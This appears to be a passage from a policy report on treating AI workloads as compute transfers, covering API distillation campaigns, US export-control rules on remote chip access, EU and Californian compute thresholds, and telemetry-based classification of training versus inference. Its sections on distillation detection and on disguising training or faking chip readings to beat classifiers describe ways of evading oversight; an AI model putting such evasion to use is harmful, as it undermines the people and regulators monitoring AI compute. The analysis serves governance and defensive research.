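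This is about 0.3% of what the 758-chip lease could supply at training utilisation. All 16 million exchanges would take the 758 chips about one day out of ninety at the 10% utilisation assumed for inference. The same chips, at 40% utilisation, could then train a 32-billion-parameter student on the resulting 32 billion tokens in under six hours.

Two thousand tokens per exchange is probably too low for long coding sessions. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,400 to 25,000 each. That would raise the FLOP to 1.3% to 3.5% of the lease, and the chip time to 5 to 12 days.

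CNAS uses Lambert's estimate to argue that, even divided among the three companies, each share of the tokens would exceed R1's entire fine-tuning set "by orders of magnitude". An equal division would give each company 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion tokens in R1's set, which is about one order of magnitude. The division was also far from equal. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would hold at most about 3.8 billion tokens, fewer than R1's set, while MiniMax's 13 million would hold roughly 20 to 50 times as many as R1's set. The February figures therefore support the argument fairly well for MiniMax and not at all for DeepSeek, though DeepSeek's alleged volume in July was far larger.

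A notification duty measured in compute would miss a campaign like the one in February. The $6.4 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP is less than a thousandth of the $10^{25}$ threshold that some laws use for training, and it was spread over thousands of accounts. The largest campaign alleged since then, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, would have kept between 370 and 990 H100s busy from May to July if the exchanges were as long as Lambert estimates for the earlier campaigns. That range includes the 758 chips at which the US licence rule begins. But someone would first have to add up the use by all the accounts, and the total would look like the load from one large business customer.

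### What an API operator can see

A provider that rents bare chips to an API operator usually can't tell who sent each request. The operator can see the prompts, answers, account, payment method, network address and volume of use. CNAS groups these signals by prompt, identity, network and behaviour, and concludes that developers have near-total visibility of requests made through their own APIs.

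The operator isn't always the model's developer. When a customer reaches Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share prompts and outputs with the companies whose models it hosts. If a customer uses several operators, each sees only some of the customer's requests, and CNAS thinks uncertainty about US competition and privacy law slows information sharing between the companies.

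Anthropic describes distillation traffic as high-volume, highly repetitive and concentrated on a few abilities. One of its examples is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The prompt is harmless by itself, but Anthropic became suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The US agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions with traffic on the scale of a large company's.

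Plenty of ordinary work is also large and repetitive. An insurer might send 50,000 claims with the same instructions, and a university might test a model's abilities with thousands of questions. False identities and coordination between accounts help to distinguish distillation from such work, but they are signs of concealment, which a customer who distils with permission doesn't need. The operator would then have to judge the customer's purpose from its prompts.

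The companies report that their defences now work much better. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026), Anthropic estimates from early evidence that it has cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%, though it can only count the extraction it recognises. The Straits Times reports that, by Anthropic's own account, the false-positive rate is below 0.1%. OpenAI found in internal tests that attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's tests, and much of what Anthropic describes, concern hidden reasoning. They provide little evidence about student models trained on ordinary answers, and such models did well in OpenAI's own study.

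Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% can produce many false alarms when most traffic is innocent. Suppose an operator receives a billion requests a day, of which 3 million are for distillation (about the peak that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba). If its system catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it flags about 2.85 million requests correctly and 1 million wrongly, so about a quarter of its alarms are false. If defences then cut distillation by 99%, to 30,000 requests a day, the system still flags about a million innocent requests, and 97% of its alarms are false. The real false-positive rate may be well below 0.1%, and operators can combine many signals before they close an account, but a given alarm is always less reliable when distillation is rarer.

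False alarms cost customers money and may do them worse harm. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic's system can block a legitimate request and still charge for it. The US agencies advise companies to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation. A wrongly suspected customer would then unknowingly pay for worse answers, which could do damage if the customer used them to check medical records or write software. A government that passed a false alarm to another government could also wrongly identify a company as a copier of foreign technology.

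### Compute, capability or service

API access doesn't fit the idea of a compute transfer well, because the customer can't choose what software the chips run and the amount of computing is usually small. CNAS argues that distillation on US infrastructure saves Chinese developers' own chips for other uses. On the assumptions above, the February campaign saved them between one and twelve days of computing on 758 H100s. The developers mainly gained the teacher model's answers, which they couldn't have produced with their own models however many chips they had.

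If the student model improves, the customer has gained capability that it keeps after its account closes. The API supplies only part of what the customer needs to train a better student. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for large AI developers, notes that a student's abilities depend partly on the number of outputs and partly on the compute available to train it. The customer also needs a good starting model and people who know how to train it. A company with none of these gets only the answers, but one with all of them can gain a great deal from a few billion tokens.

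The capability is also transferred after the API call, and in a different place. The operator delivers text, and the customer then decides whether to read it, sell it or train on it, usually on chips the operator never sees. Martindale reports a trade in other people's conversations with AI models, so the company that trains on the text may not be the one that called the model. Once a developer openly releases a distilled model, others can distil that model without sending any requests abroad.

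API access is therefore best described as the sale of a service, which becomes a transfer of capability only if the customer trains a model on the outputs. A state that wanted notice of distillation would have to define the event by how many outputs a customer collects and what the customer does with them. It would also have to get its evidence from API operators, because it could learn almost nothing about distillation by counting chips or FLOP.

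## Which workloads do existing laws treat as transfers?

US export rules come closest to defining a transfer of compute, because officials have had to decide whether someone who uses a chip over a network has received anything. European and Californian laws instead count the computation that went into a model, regardless of who owned the chips or where they were.

### A service, not an export

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, concluded in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud is not an export. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the agency's reasoning that the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any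 commodity, software, or technology to the user".

BIS reasoned similarly about software. A company could host a program on a US server and let foreigners use it remotely, as long as they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. A model API fits this description well because the weights stay with the operator, more so than a fine-tuning service that lets customers download the altered weights.

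These opinions depended on what the provider sent, so the workload made no difference. A Chinese company could rent a cluster for pretraining on the same terms as for payroll. It could also take the trained model away, because it had made the model itself and the provider had sent nothing.

In October 2023 BIS restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the rule did not expressly specify whether this included chips in a third country if a Chinese company rented their computing power. Many companies assumed it didn't, and data centres multiplied in Southeast Asia.

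### The focus on training

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US infrastructure providers and their foreign resellers report certain foreign customers to the government. According to Ankura's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule Impacting AI And U.S. IaaS* (2024), the duty would apply when a transaction "results or could result" in the training of a large AI model, or when a later change to the arrangement could have that result. Under the "could result" wording, a provider would have had to report some customers based on what their chips could do, without knowing what they ran. The proposal covered only training. Although it concerned domestic reporting, it resembles the first half of a treaty notification duty.

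A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. It treated a finished model as an item that could be exported separately from the chips. BIS never enforced the framework and formally withdrew it in November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the withdrawal also removed the control on weights.

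When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, it also issued a policy statement about foreign data centres with Chinese customers. BIS warned that access to advanced chips "for training AI models" could enable military-intelligence uses and weapons of mass destruction, according to Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement* (2025). A supplier could need a licence if it knew that a data centre would use its chips to train models "for or on behalf of" companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. Under US export law, knowledge includes awareness that such use is highly probable.

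The statement did not make every such training job illegal. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes training for these companies as a red flag that a supplier would have to look into. A foreign company that trained a model capable of supporting the prohibited uses could also be added to the Entity List, the US government's list of restricted trading partners, even if it had broken no rule. Fine-tuning is a form of training, so the warning could extend to it. The statement set no minimum size, so as worded it raised the same concern about a four-hour job on a few hundred chips as about a six-month pretraining run. It raised no concern about a large lease for inference.

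### Capacity above 12 million

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped relying on this distinction in its interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to or for companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Arms-embargoed countries include China, Russia and Iran.

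According to its summary, the rule is meant to prevent these companies from training advanced models. BIS also writes that the computing power can be used for "training or running" such models. Several of the dangers it lists, such as cyber-espionage and disinformation, come mainly from running a model. The licence requirement applies to access to computing power, so it covers pretraining, fine-tuning and inference.

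In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the rule's aim as bringing controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipment. Someone who buys a chip can run anything on it, and BIS now views a large rental in much the same way.

Aggregate TPP measures the capacity of the chips rather than the work they do. For each chip,

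$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times (\text{trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second}) \times (\text{bit length}).$$

A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication followed by one addition, and the bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. An H100 can perform about 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is $2 \times 494.75 \times 16 = 15{,}832$. The aggregate TPP is the sum across all the chips, so it takes 758 H100s to exceed 12 million. According to the National Law Review, 334 B200s or 223 B300s would also be enough.

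The leases reported in the press are far above this threshold. ByteDance's planned lease of 36,000 B200s in Malaysia is about 108 times the threshold, and INF Tech's lease of 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta is about seven times. The withdrawn 2025 framework would have let a company export 26.9 million TPP to each customer every year without a licence, more than twice the threshold.

TPP is a rate, so it doesn't measure how long the customer uses the chips. A customer that rents 757 H100s for three years stays just below the threshold, yet at 40% utilisation it could perform about $2.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. One that rents 758 for a week is above the threshold but could perform less than 1% as much. TPP also leaves out memory speed, which matters a lot for inference. Still, a supplier can calculate it from a list of chips without knowing anything about the customer's code.

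The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. The National Law Review quotes BIS as saying that the links can be digital as well as physical, so a company can't avoid the rule by dividing one pretraining run among several connected sites. The rule is less clear for reinforcement learning, where the clusters that generate attempts may do no more than download new weights from ordinary cloud storage. These clusters are plainly working on one project, but it is debatable whether they share resources "as a unified whole".

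BIS also now maintains that "for an entity" in its 2023 rule has always covered a data centre where a Chinese company is the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than 50% of the total compute. This test has no minimum size and, again, applies to any workload. If a data centre holds 500 H100s and a Chinese company rents 300 of them, the company has only 4.7 million TPP but 60% of the capacity, so the supplier would have needed a licence under the 2023 rule.

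Some lawyers have questioned BIS's account of the earlier rules. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "contestable", and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney write that the earlier rules "arguably" did not prevent remote use. BIS still advises companies to report themselves if they broke the older rule as BIS now reads it.

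The new rule can also apply long after the chips arrive. If a foreign data centre begins to supply covered companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)" that needs authorisation, even though no chip has moved and the owner may have had no part in the original sale. This is the closest US law comes to the meaning of "transfer" used here. Data centres that were already supplying such companies have 90 days from publication, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

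The National Law Review points out that the rule doesn't cover chips in US data centres, because they haven't been exported. A Chinese company would fall under the rule if it rented a large cluster in Malaysia, but not if it rented the same cluster in Virginia. This gap comes from the structure of export law, and there would be no reason to copy it in a treaty based on what customers gain.

### Recommendation without generation

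The rule's only workload-based exemption is for commercial recommender systems, which rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. To qualify, a system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for this purpose, and the data centre must provide the computing power only for such systems.

This exemption depends on the kind of system the computing power is for. It applies to computing power supplied exclusively for systems such as a shop's recommender, and would seem to include both training and inference, since the shop has to train the recommender before running it. A video platform that ranks clips can qualify, but one that answers questions about them can't, even if both use the same number of chips.

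Lawyers describe the excluded systems in slightly different ways. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a system that generates text, images, audio, video, software or other new content does not qualify. WilmerHale likewise says the exclusion covers systems designed or used to generate content. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) describes the exclusion more broadly, as covering "systems incorporating generative models".

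The difference could affect many ordinary businesses. Suppose a shop uses a language model to convert product descriptions into lists of numbers, and a second program ranks the products by comparing those lists. The customer sees only the ranking. The shop has a reasonable case for the exemption if the test is whether the system generates new content, but no case if any generative component disqualifies the system. If the shop later adds a sentence explaining each recommendation, it probably loses the exemption under either test.

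Suppliers who rely on the exemption must tell BIS who the customer is, how much aggregate TPP it receives and what checks they have made. Katten notes that the preamble lets operators serving recommender systems continue for 90 days, after which they would need a licence. This appears to contradict the exemption, so Katten recommends confirming that the exemption is available before relying on it. The rule is open for comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS may still resolve the conflict.

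A cluster can also change from an exempt use to a covered one without any change in hardware, customer or contract. ByteDance, for example, runs recommender systems and also develops language models. If it moved an exempt cluster from ranking videos to serving a chatbot, the data centre would need a licence, and its operator would have to notice the change.

### Are ordinary API subscriptions caught?

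The rule covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power, which leaves room for argument about APIs. In the preamble, BIS gives the example of a data centre whose customer is not itself from a restricted country. The supplier needs a licence if it has reason to know that this customer is training models for a covered company, taking part in such training, or "providing SI models" to one. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the US government's new term for AI.)

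If a company in Singapore rents 2,000 H100s in Japan, runs an open-weight model on them, and sells API access to a manufacturer in Shenzhen, it could be said to provide a model to a Chinese company. But "providing" a model might mean only handing over its weights or building one to order. That narrower meaning fits the rest of BIS's example, which is about training models for someone else, while the references to indirect access and to running models fit the wider one.

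Law firms' summaries of the rule suggest different answers for API access. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the gap that BIS wanted to close as access to the "computing output" of advanced chips, and reads the rule as covering remote access used "to train or supply models" for restricted companies. This reading could well include APIs, which deliver little besides computing output. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't define remote access, and explains the term as using the computing power of another company's chips, typically by renting capacity. An API subscriber doesn't rent capacity in that sense. Legal 500 says the rule greatly narrows BIS's older position on remote services but doesn't entirely overturn it, so the old opinion about hosted software may still protect API access.

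The size threshold probably matters more than the definition. On the earlier assumptions for a 70-billion-parameter model, 758 H100s process about 46 billion tokens a day. A Chinese company with 1,000 employees who each use 100,000 tokens a day would therefore occupy fewer than two H100s. If only the capacity used by covered companies counts towards the 12 million, an ordinary subscription falls far below it.

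Several subscriptions together might be covered. WilmerHale describes BIS as counting the access that covered companies receive at a data centre or across linked ones, which suggests a single total for all of them. On that basis, about 460 companies like the one above would together reach the threshold. But Katten advises data centres to track the compute allocated to each customer group, which suggests a separate total for each group. An API operator with many small Chinese customers could be covered under the first method but not the second.

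Ordinary API subscriptions are therefore probably not covered, because each uses little computing power. The rule also doesn't cover requests answered in the United States, however much computing power they use. It is less clear whether it covers large contracts served from other countries, or operators there with a great many Chinese business customers. The alleged distillation campaigns partly belong in this group, since Alibaba's may have occupied several hundred H100s. If those chips had been outside the United States, the campaign might have passed the threshold, but an operator that didn't know who was behind the accounts would have struggled to attribute the use to Alibaba.

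### The Remote Access Security Act

The legal basis for the rule is also uncertain. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it explicit authority to control remote access. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that BIS thought the law needed to change, and doubts whether existing law supports every part of the new rule.

The House and Senate have considered texts that differ in which cloud services they cover. The House version, passed in January 2026, covers access to a controlled item over a network connection, including through a cloud computing service. Because this wording isn't limited to one type of service, it appears to cover software services, and so perhaps model APIs. The Senate text is limited to infrastructure as a service, so it would cover a customer who rents bare chips, whether for pretraining or for inference, but not one who uses a managed platform.

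The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy criticised that omission and has proposed adding managed platforms to the narrower text, without extending it to everyone who uses a chatbot. Of the three versions, this one comes closest to basing coverage on what customers can take away, though it would treat a fine-tuning service whose operator keeps the weights the same as a platform that lets customers export them.

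The House text would give the government power to write controls, but officials would still have to decide which kinds of access to restrict, so even this bill would not require a licence for every API call. It had not become law as of 18 November 2026, according to WilmerHale. If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

### Counting what went into a model

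The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. Applying this threshold requires a definition of which computation counts as training, which the European Commission provided in guidelines published in July 2025.

The Commission counts computation that contributes to a model's capabilities before release, including pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training examples written by a model). Generating these examples is inference, but the Commission adds that computation to the training total of the model that learns from them. None of the US rules links inference to what the developer does with the output.

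Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data changes most totals only slightly. If a developer spent the whole 90-day lease of 758 H100s generating training data, that would add about $5.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, or 6% of the $10^{25}$ threshold. Counting it prevents developers from excluding a large part of a project's compute by moving it into data generation. But the total then can't be calculated from the training cluster alone, because the data may have been generated months earlier on other chips in another country.

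The guidelines also set a point at which someone who modifies a model takes on the duties of a supplier. This happens when the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute:

$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}}.$$

By the rule of thumb, training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The 758 chips would need about 81 days at 40% utilisation to perform one third of that, or $2.1 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The four-hour fine-tuning run described earlier uses 0.07% of the original compute, so the company that ran it would remain an ordinary user of someone else's model. Cursor's Composer 2.5 is at the other extreme, with nearly six times the compute of its base model.

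Runs dominated by reinforcement learning are harder to classify. By the rule of thumb, a separate company that carried out Beam's RL run on the finished base model would exceed the one-third threshold if the attempts averaged more than about 60,000 tokens. Measured in chip-days, it would exceed the threshold several times over.

If a company doesn't know how much compute the original developer used and can't estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold at one third of $10^{25}$ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and one third of $10^{23}$ FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The 758 chips would reach the second threshold, $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, in about 31 hours. The same job on the same model could therefore fall above or below the threshold depending on what the original developer had published.

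A relative threshold also allows more additional training as models grow. Someone who modifies a model trained with $10^{26}$ FLOP could add $3 \times 10^{25}$ without becoming its supplier, although that is three times the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk in a new model. The rule suits its purpose of deciding who should be responsible for a model, but it would be a poor guide to how much capability the extra training has added.

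California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, uses a higher threshold of $10^{26}$ operations to define a "frontier model". The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. The list does not include generating synthetic data, so it is less clear than in Europe whether that counts.

The Californian duties fall on a "frontier developer", meaning one that has used, or intends to use, that much computing power on the model. They therefore do not cover a small company that briefly fine-tunes a very large open model. The definition may also leave a gap when two companies share the training. If one company pretrained a model with $6 \times 10^{25}$ operations and another added the same amount, the total would exceed the threshold, but neither company would have reached it alone.

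Both laws treat API access as a way of supplying a model. A developer that offers its model in the EU through an API has placed it on the European market, and in California, making a frontier model available for others to use counts as deploying it. The developer must then publish or document certain information about the model. Neither law requires anyone to report who the customer is, where the chips were or who rented them. A treaty could borrow the laws' counting methods, but it would need its own definition of a transfer.

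| Rule and status | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Inference | API access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS opinions, 2009–2014 (narrowed in 2026) | Renting capacity is not an export | Same; less clear if the customer downloads an operator's weights | Renting capacity is not an export | Not an export if the customer can't download the software |
| BIS statement, May 2025 | Red flag if done for a covered company | Red flag, as a form of training | Not singled out | Not singled out |
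| BIS rule, November 2026 (in force, open for comment) | Licence above 12 million aggregate TPP | Same | Same; recommender systems exempt | Disputed; ordinary subscriptions probably too small |
| Remote Access Security Act, House text (not law) | Could be controlled | Could be controlled | Could be controlled | Apparently could be controlled |
| Remote Access Security Act, Senate text (not law) | Could be controlled on rented infrastructure | Same | Same | Not covered |
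| EU AI Act and 2025 guidelines | Counts towards training compute | Counts; new duties above one third of the original compute | Counts only if it produces training data | A way of supplying a model; customers not reported |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Counts towards $10^{26}$ operations | Counts | Ordinary use does not count | A way of deploying a model; customers not reported |

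## Can cloud providers tell training from inference?

If states wanted to treat training and inference differently, someone would have to establish which one took place. A provider that rents out bare chips doesn't normally read its customers' code or data, so it would have to infer the kind of job from hardware measurements, which is called workload classification. Small studies from 2026 suggest that this works well for ordinary training and inference. Researchers know much less about how well it works for reinforcement learning, where most of the chips run inference even though the customer is training a model.

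### What providers record

Providers record which chips a customer reserved, how the chips are connected and how long the customer kept them, because they charge for all of this. They meter the data that enters and leaves the data centre. To keep the hardware working, they also monitor power and the traffic between servers, and some track how busy each chip's arithmetic units and memory are.

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. They learned that providers often already collected such technical measurements and used them to understand customers' workloads and improve their services. The sample was small, and the interviews took place before most of the large leases described earlier. The researchers judged that providers could probably recognise large-scale pretraining and inference. Their rating doesn't cover fine-tuning or RL,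 which they expected to differ from pretraining partly in scale. Scale has since become a poor way to tell them apart, as Beam's RL run took about twice as many chip-days as its pretraining.

A provider can answer some questions from reservation records without classifying the workload. Even if the 758 H100s in the worked example ran at their peak 16-bit speed for all 90 days, they would perform only about $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The provider could therefore rule out a 16-bit training run of $10^{25}$ FLOP on that lease alone.

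### The rhythm of a training run

Training and inference draw power in different patterns. Training repeats a cycle thousands of times: a forward pass, a backward pass and an update of the weights. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a dataset of power measurements, shows this cycle in fine-tuning. Each forward pass produces a short burst of high power, and the backward pass lasts longer and varies more. Power drops almost to the chip's baseline whenever the job pauses to save a copy of the model. When a chip serves a model, its power jumps as it reads a prompt and changes again as it writes the answer, but there are no large, regular drops while requests keep coming.

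The chips in a training run also have to combine their results at every step, so their power use and network traffic rise and fall together. Data centre operators like to install more servers than their power supply could feed at full load, because the servers rarely all peak at once. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which inference left about 21% of headroom for this, but training left only about 3% because its peaks coincide.

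According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review, large training runs also typically keep thousands of chips at or near their rated power for days to months, while demand for inference follows users' daily and weekly habits.

### 1,404 short runs

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports the most detailed test of whether software can use such signs. The researchers ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop graphics card to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 inference and 185 other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. In 421 of the training runs, the researchers disguised what the chips were doing.

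Once a second, the researchers recorded nine values that recent Nvidia chips report without slowing down. These cover how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and data traffic in and out. None of them contains the customer's code or data. The researchers divided the records into overlapping 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, such as the average power draw and how regularly it rises and falls. A random forest, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees, then labelled each window as training or not.

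The classifier was right 98.2% of the time on runs that it hadn't learned from. It recognised 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.1% of other windows as training. Deliberately disguising training lowers the detection rate, which fell to between 43% and 87% for the hardest kinds of disguise that the classifier had not seen before.

Rahman and Tajdari argue that training can always be detected from its energy use, because training on a token takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it. But a provider doesn't know how many tokens a customer processed, and an inference job with three times as many tokens would use about as much energy. In Rahman and Tajdari's own tests on an H100, the balance between arithmetic and memory traffic also fell within the range for training in 101 of 286 non-training set-ups. The classifier therefore has to rely on how the readings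 change over time.

The paper reports 100% accuracy on new, undisguised jobs, yet it also reports false alarms, which must come from undisguised jobs because the researchers disguised only training. The accuracy and false-alarm figures probably come from different versions of the classifier. If so, learning to catch disguised training made the classifier more likely to mistake other work for training, and a provider that doesn't expect disguise could use a more lenient version. It could also raise the threshold for an alarm without retraining the classifier.

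The classifier was also accurate on chip models it hadn't been trained on. When the researchers trained it on eight models and tested it on the ninth, accuracy was above 99% whichever model they left out. But all nine were Nvidia chips, so the results may not hold for chips from Huawei, AMD or Google.

The larger worry is that the tests were small. No job used more than eight chips, all in one server, and the 1,404 runs took about 65 hours in total, or less than three minutes each on average. The study also didn't include a server answering many users at once, which is what a chatbot company rents chips to do. Large training runs may be easier to recognise than small ones because they need a lot of synchronised traffic, and the classifier did better on disguised training across several chips than on a single chip. It is still unknown whether a busy chatbot service would set off more false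 alarms than the test jobs did.

### Probes, puzzles and simulated data centres

Rahman and Tajdari assume that the readings are genuine, but whoever controls the software that collects them could invent readings or replay old ones from an innocent job. The provider can do this, and perhaps a customer who controls the server's whole operating system can too. A customer who rents an isolated share of a server usually can't.

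Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 instead of using the chip's own readings. They took 930 five-second recordings, at about ten million measurements per second, while the chip ran 17 open models and 25 non-AI jobs. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. The weight update was the easiest part of training to recognise, because the chip is then mostly moving data through memory and its power signal goes quiet.

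The result is limited because the inference jobs only read text and never wrote any, unlike a chatbot. But this made the comparison strict, since a model's training and inference recordings used batches of the same size and differed only in the task. Every training recording also contained at least one complete weight update. An auditor would need access to the building to attach such probes, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect that the authority would probably have to monitor continuously on site.

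A third approach doesn't require trusting the chip or the computer that controls it. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) send the chip puzzles that are slow to solve without the chip's large, fast memory or its many parallel processors, and time the replies. On one older Nvidia chip, replies took longer when a language model was running at the same time, and longer still with a bigger model. The method can therefore reveal that a chip is busy with another job. But the language models in these tests were running inference, and a slow reply would not show whether the other job was training.

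There is less evidence for whole data centres. In April 2026 Ansari wrote that no published study had measured how often power monitoring misidentifies other work as training. Rahman and Tajdari, and Gargiulo and Kulp, have since published error rates for small groups of chips and for one chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) applies power monitoring to an entire site by searching the total load for the regular pattern of a large training run. Real power traces were not available, so it uses simulated ones and shows that the method could work if data centres behave like the simulation.

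Older accuracy figures are limited evidence that providers can tell training from inference. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that were 95% accurate at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures. Ansari cites the same figure as the accuracy for identifying training, which is a different task. Heim and colleagues add that even a 5% error rate could be too high for a provider that must report customers to a regulator.

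### How many alarms would be right?

As with distillation, alarms are less reliable when the thing they look for is rare. Suppose a provider classifies 10,000 windows, of which 5% are training. At Rahman and Tajdari's rates, the classifier flags about 495 of the 500 training windows and about 291 of the other 9,500. Only 63% of its alarms are then right. In general, if a share $p$ of the windows is training, the share of correct alarms is

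$$\frac{0.989\,p}{0.989\,p + 0.0306\,(1-p)}.$$

| Share of windows that are training | True alarms in 10,000 windows | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 5% | 495 | 291 | 63% |
| 20% | 1,978 | 245 | 89% |
| 50% | 4,945 | 153 | 97% |

In the study, 97.4% of the classifier's alarms were correct, but that figure depends on more than half of the data having come from training. With the same classifier, a smaller share of alarms would be correct at a provider that mostly serves chatbots, and a larger share at one that rents out large, tightly connected clusters, because its customers are more likely to be training.

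But a provider can check many windows before acting. A 90-day lease contains 259,200 windows per chip. Suppose the provider looks at ten minutes of one chip's work, or 20 windows, and calls it training only if more than half are flagged. If the errors were independent, the provider would mistake an inference job for training less than once in a hundred billion times.

The errors are unlikely to be independent. An unusual inference job that resembles training at noon will probably still resemble it at midnight. In the worst case, the false alarms all come from about 3% of inference customers, whose jobs always look like training. Among 1,000 leases, 50 of them for training, the provider would then wrongly flag about 29 however long it watched, and only 63% of its alarms would be right. The truth is probably somewhere between this case and fully independent errors. A provider could find out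 by classifying leases whose purpose it already knows and checking whether the mistakes are scattered or concentrated in a few customers.

Averaging over a whole lease can also hide short jobs. The four-hour fine-tuning run in the worked example would take up 0.19% of the 90 days, far less than the share of windows the classifier flags by mistake. But the run would produce 480 flagged windows in a row on every chip involved, which should stand out if the false alarms are scattered. The provider therefore has to look for unbroken stretches of flagged windows as well as count the total.

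### What chip readings can't show

Even a perfect classifier would only identify what a chip is doing now. If a customer generates worked solutions and stores them, measurements of the chip can't show whether the text will later train another model. Outgoing data doesn't help much either, since a file of solutions looks like any other large text file.

RL is harder to classify. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), which measured the energy used to develop Olmo 3, found that chips generating attempts drew about 600 watts each, while those updating the weights drew only 130 to 220 watts because they spent so much time waiting for new attempts. Someone trying to spot training by looking for chips that run steadily near full power would therefore pick out the chips doing inference and might overlook those doing the training.

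Providers might still be able to recognize some RL runs by when their chips are busy and idle. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) measured runs on 32 H100s that went through separate phases of generation and training. In *History Rhymes* (2025), a paper on speeding up RL, the chips that finished their answers first sat idle for about 76% of the generation phase while others worked on the longest ones. A busy chatbot service would have given the idle chips new requests. A provider could look for chips that fall idle one after another and then all restart together. Newer systems that generate and train at the same time remove much of this pattern.

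If the generating chips are in a different data centre from the training chips, network traffic may be the best clue. In a run like Cursor's, every generating cluster downloads a few gigabytes of changed weights after each training step. A company serving a finished model has little reason to replace the weights that often. A generating cluster would also have no daily peak from human users, though a cluster that writes training data or runs agents overnight may not have one either. Both signals are plausible but need testing.

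None of the studies described here tests whether a classifier can recognise RL. Rahman and Tajdari's categories of training run cover supervised training, fine-tuning and training across several chips, but not RL. Gargiulo and Kulp tested three forms of training, none of them RL. The two energy papers measured RL without trying to classify it. The 98.9% recall may not hold for RL. Even classifying every chip correctly wouldn't be enough to identify RL, because a provider that hosted only the machines generating attempts could correctly report a pure inference job.

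Chip readings also don't identify the model. Memory use gives a rough idea of its size, but the customer could be serving a free model, its own model or a stolen one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a secure processor next to each AI chip that would issue receipts for the work done. These receipts could prove that a given model was used, but they would need new hardware.

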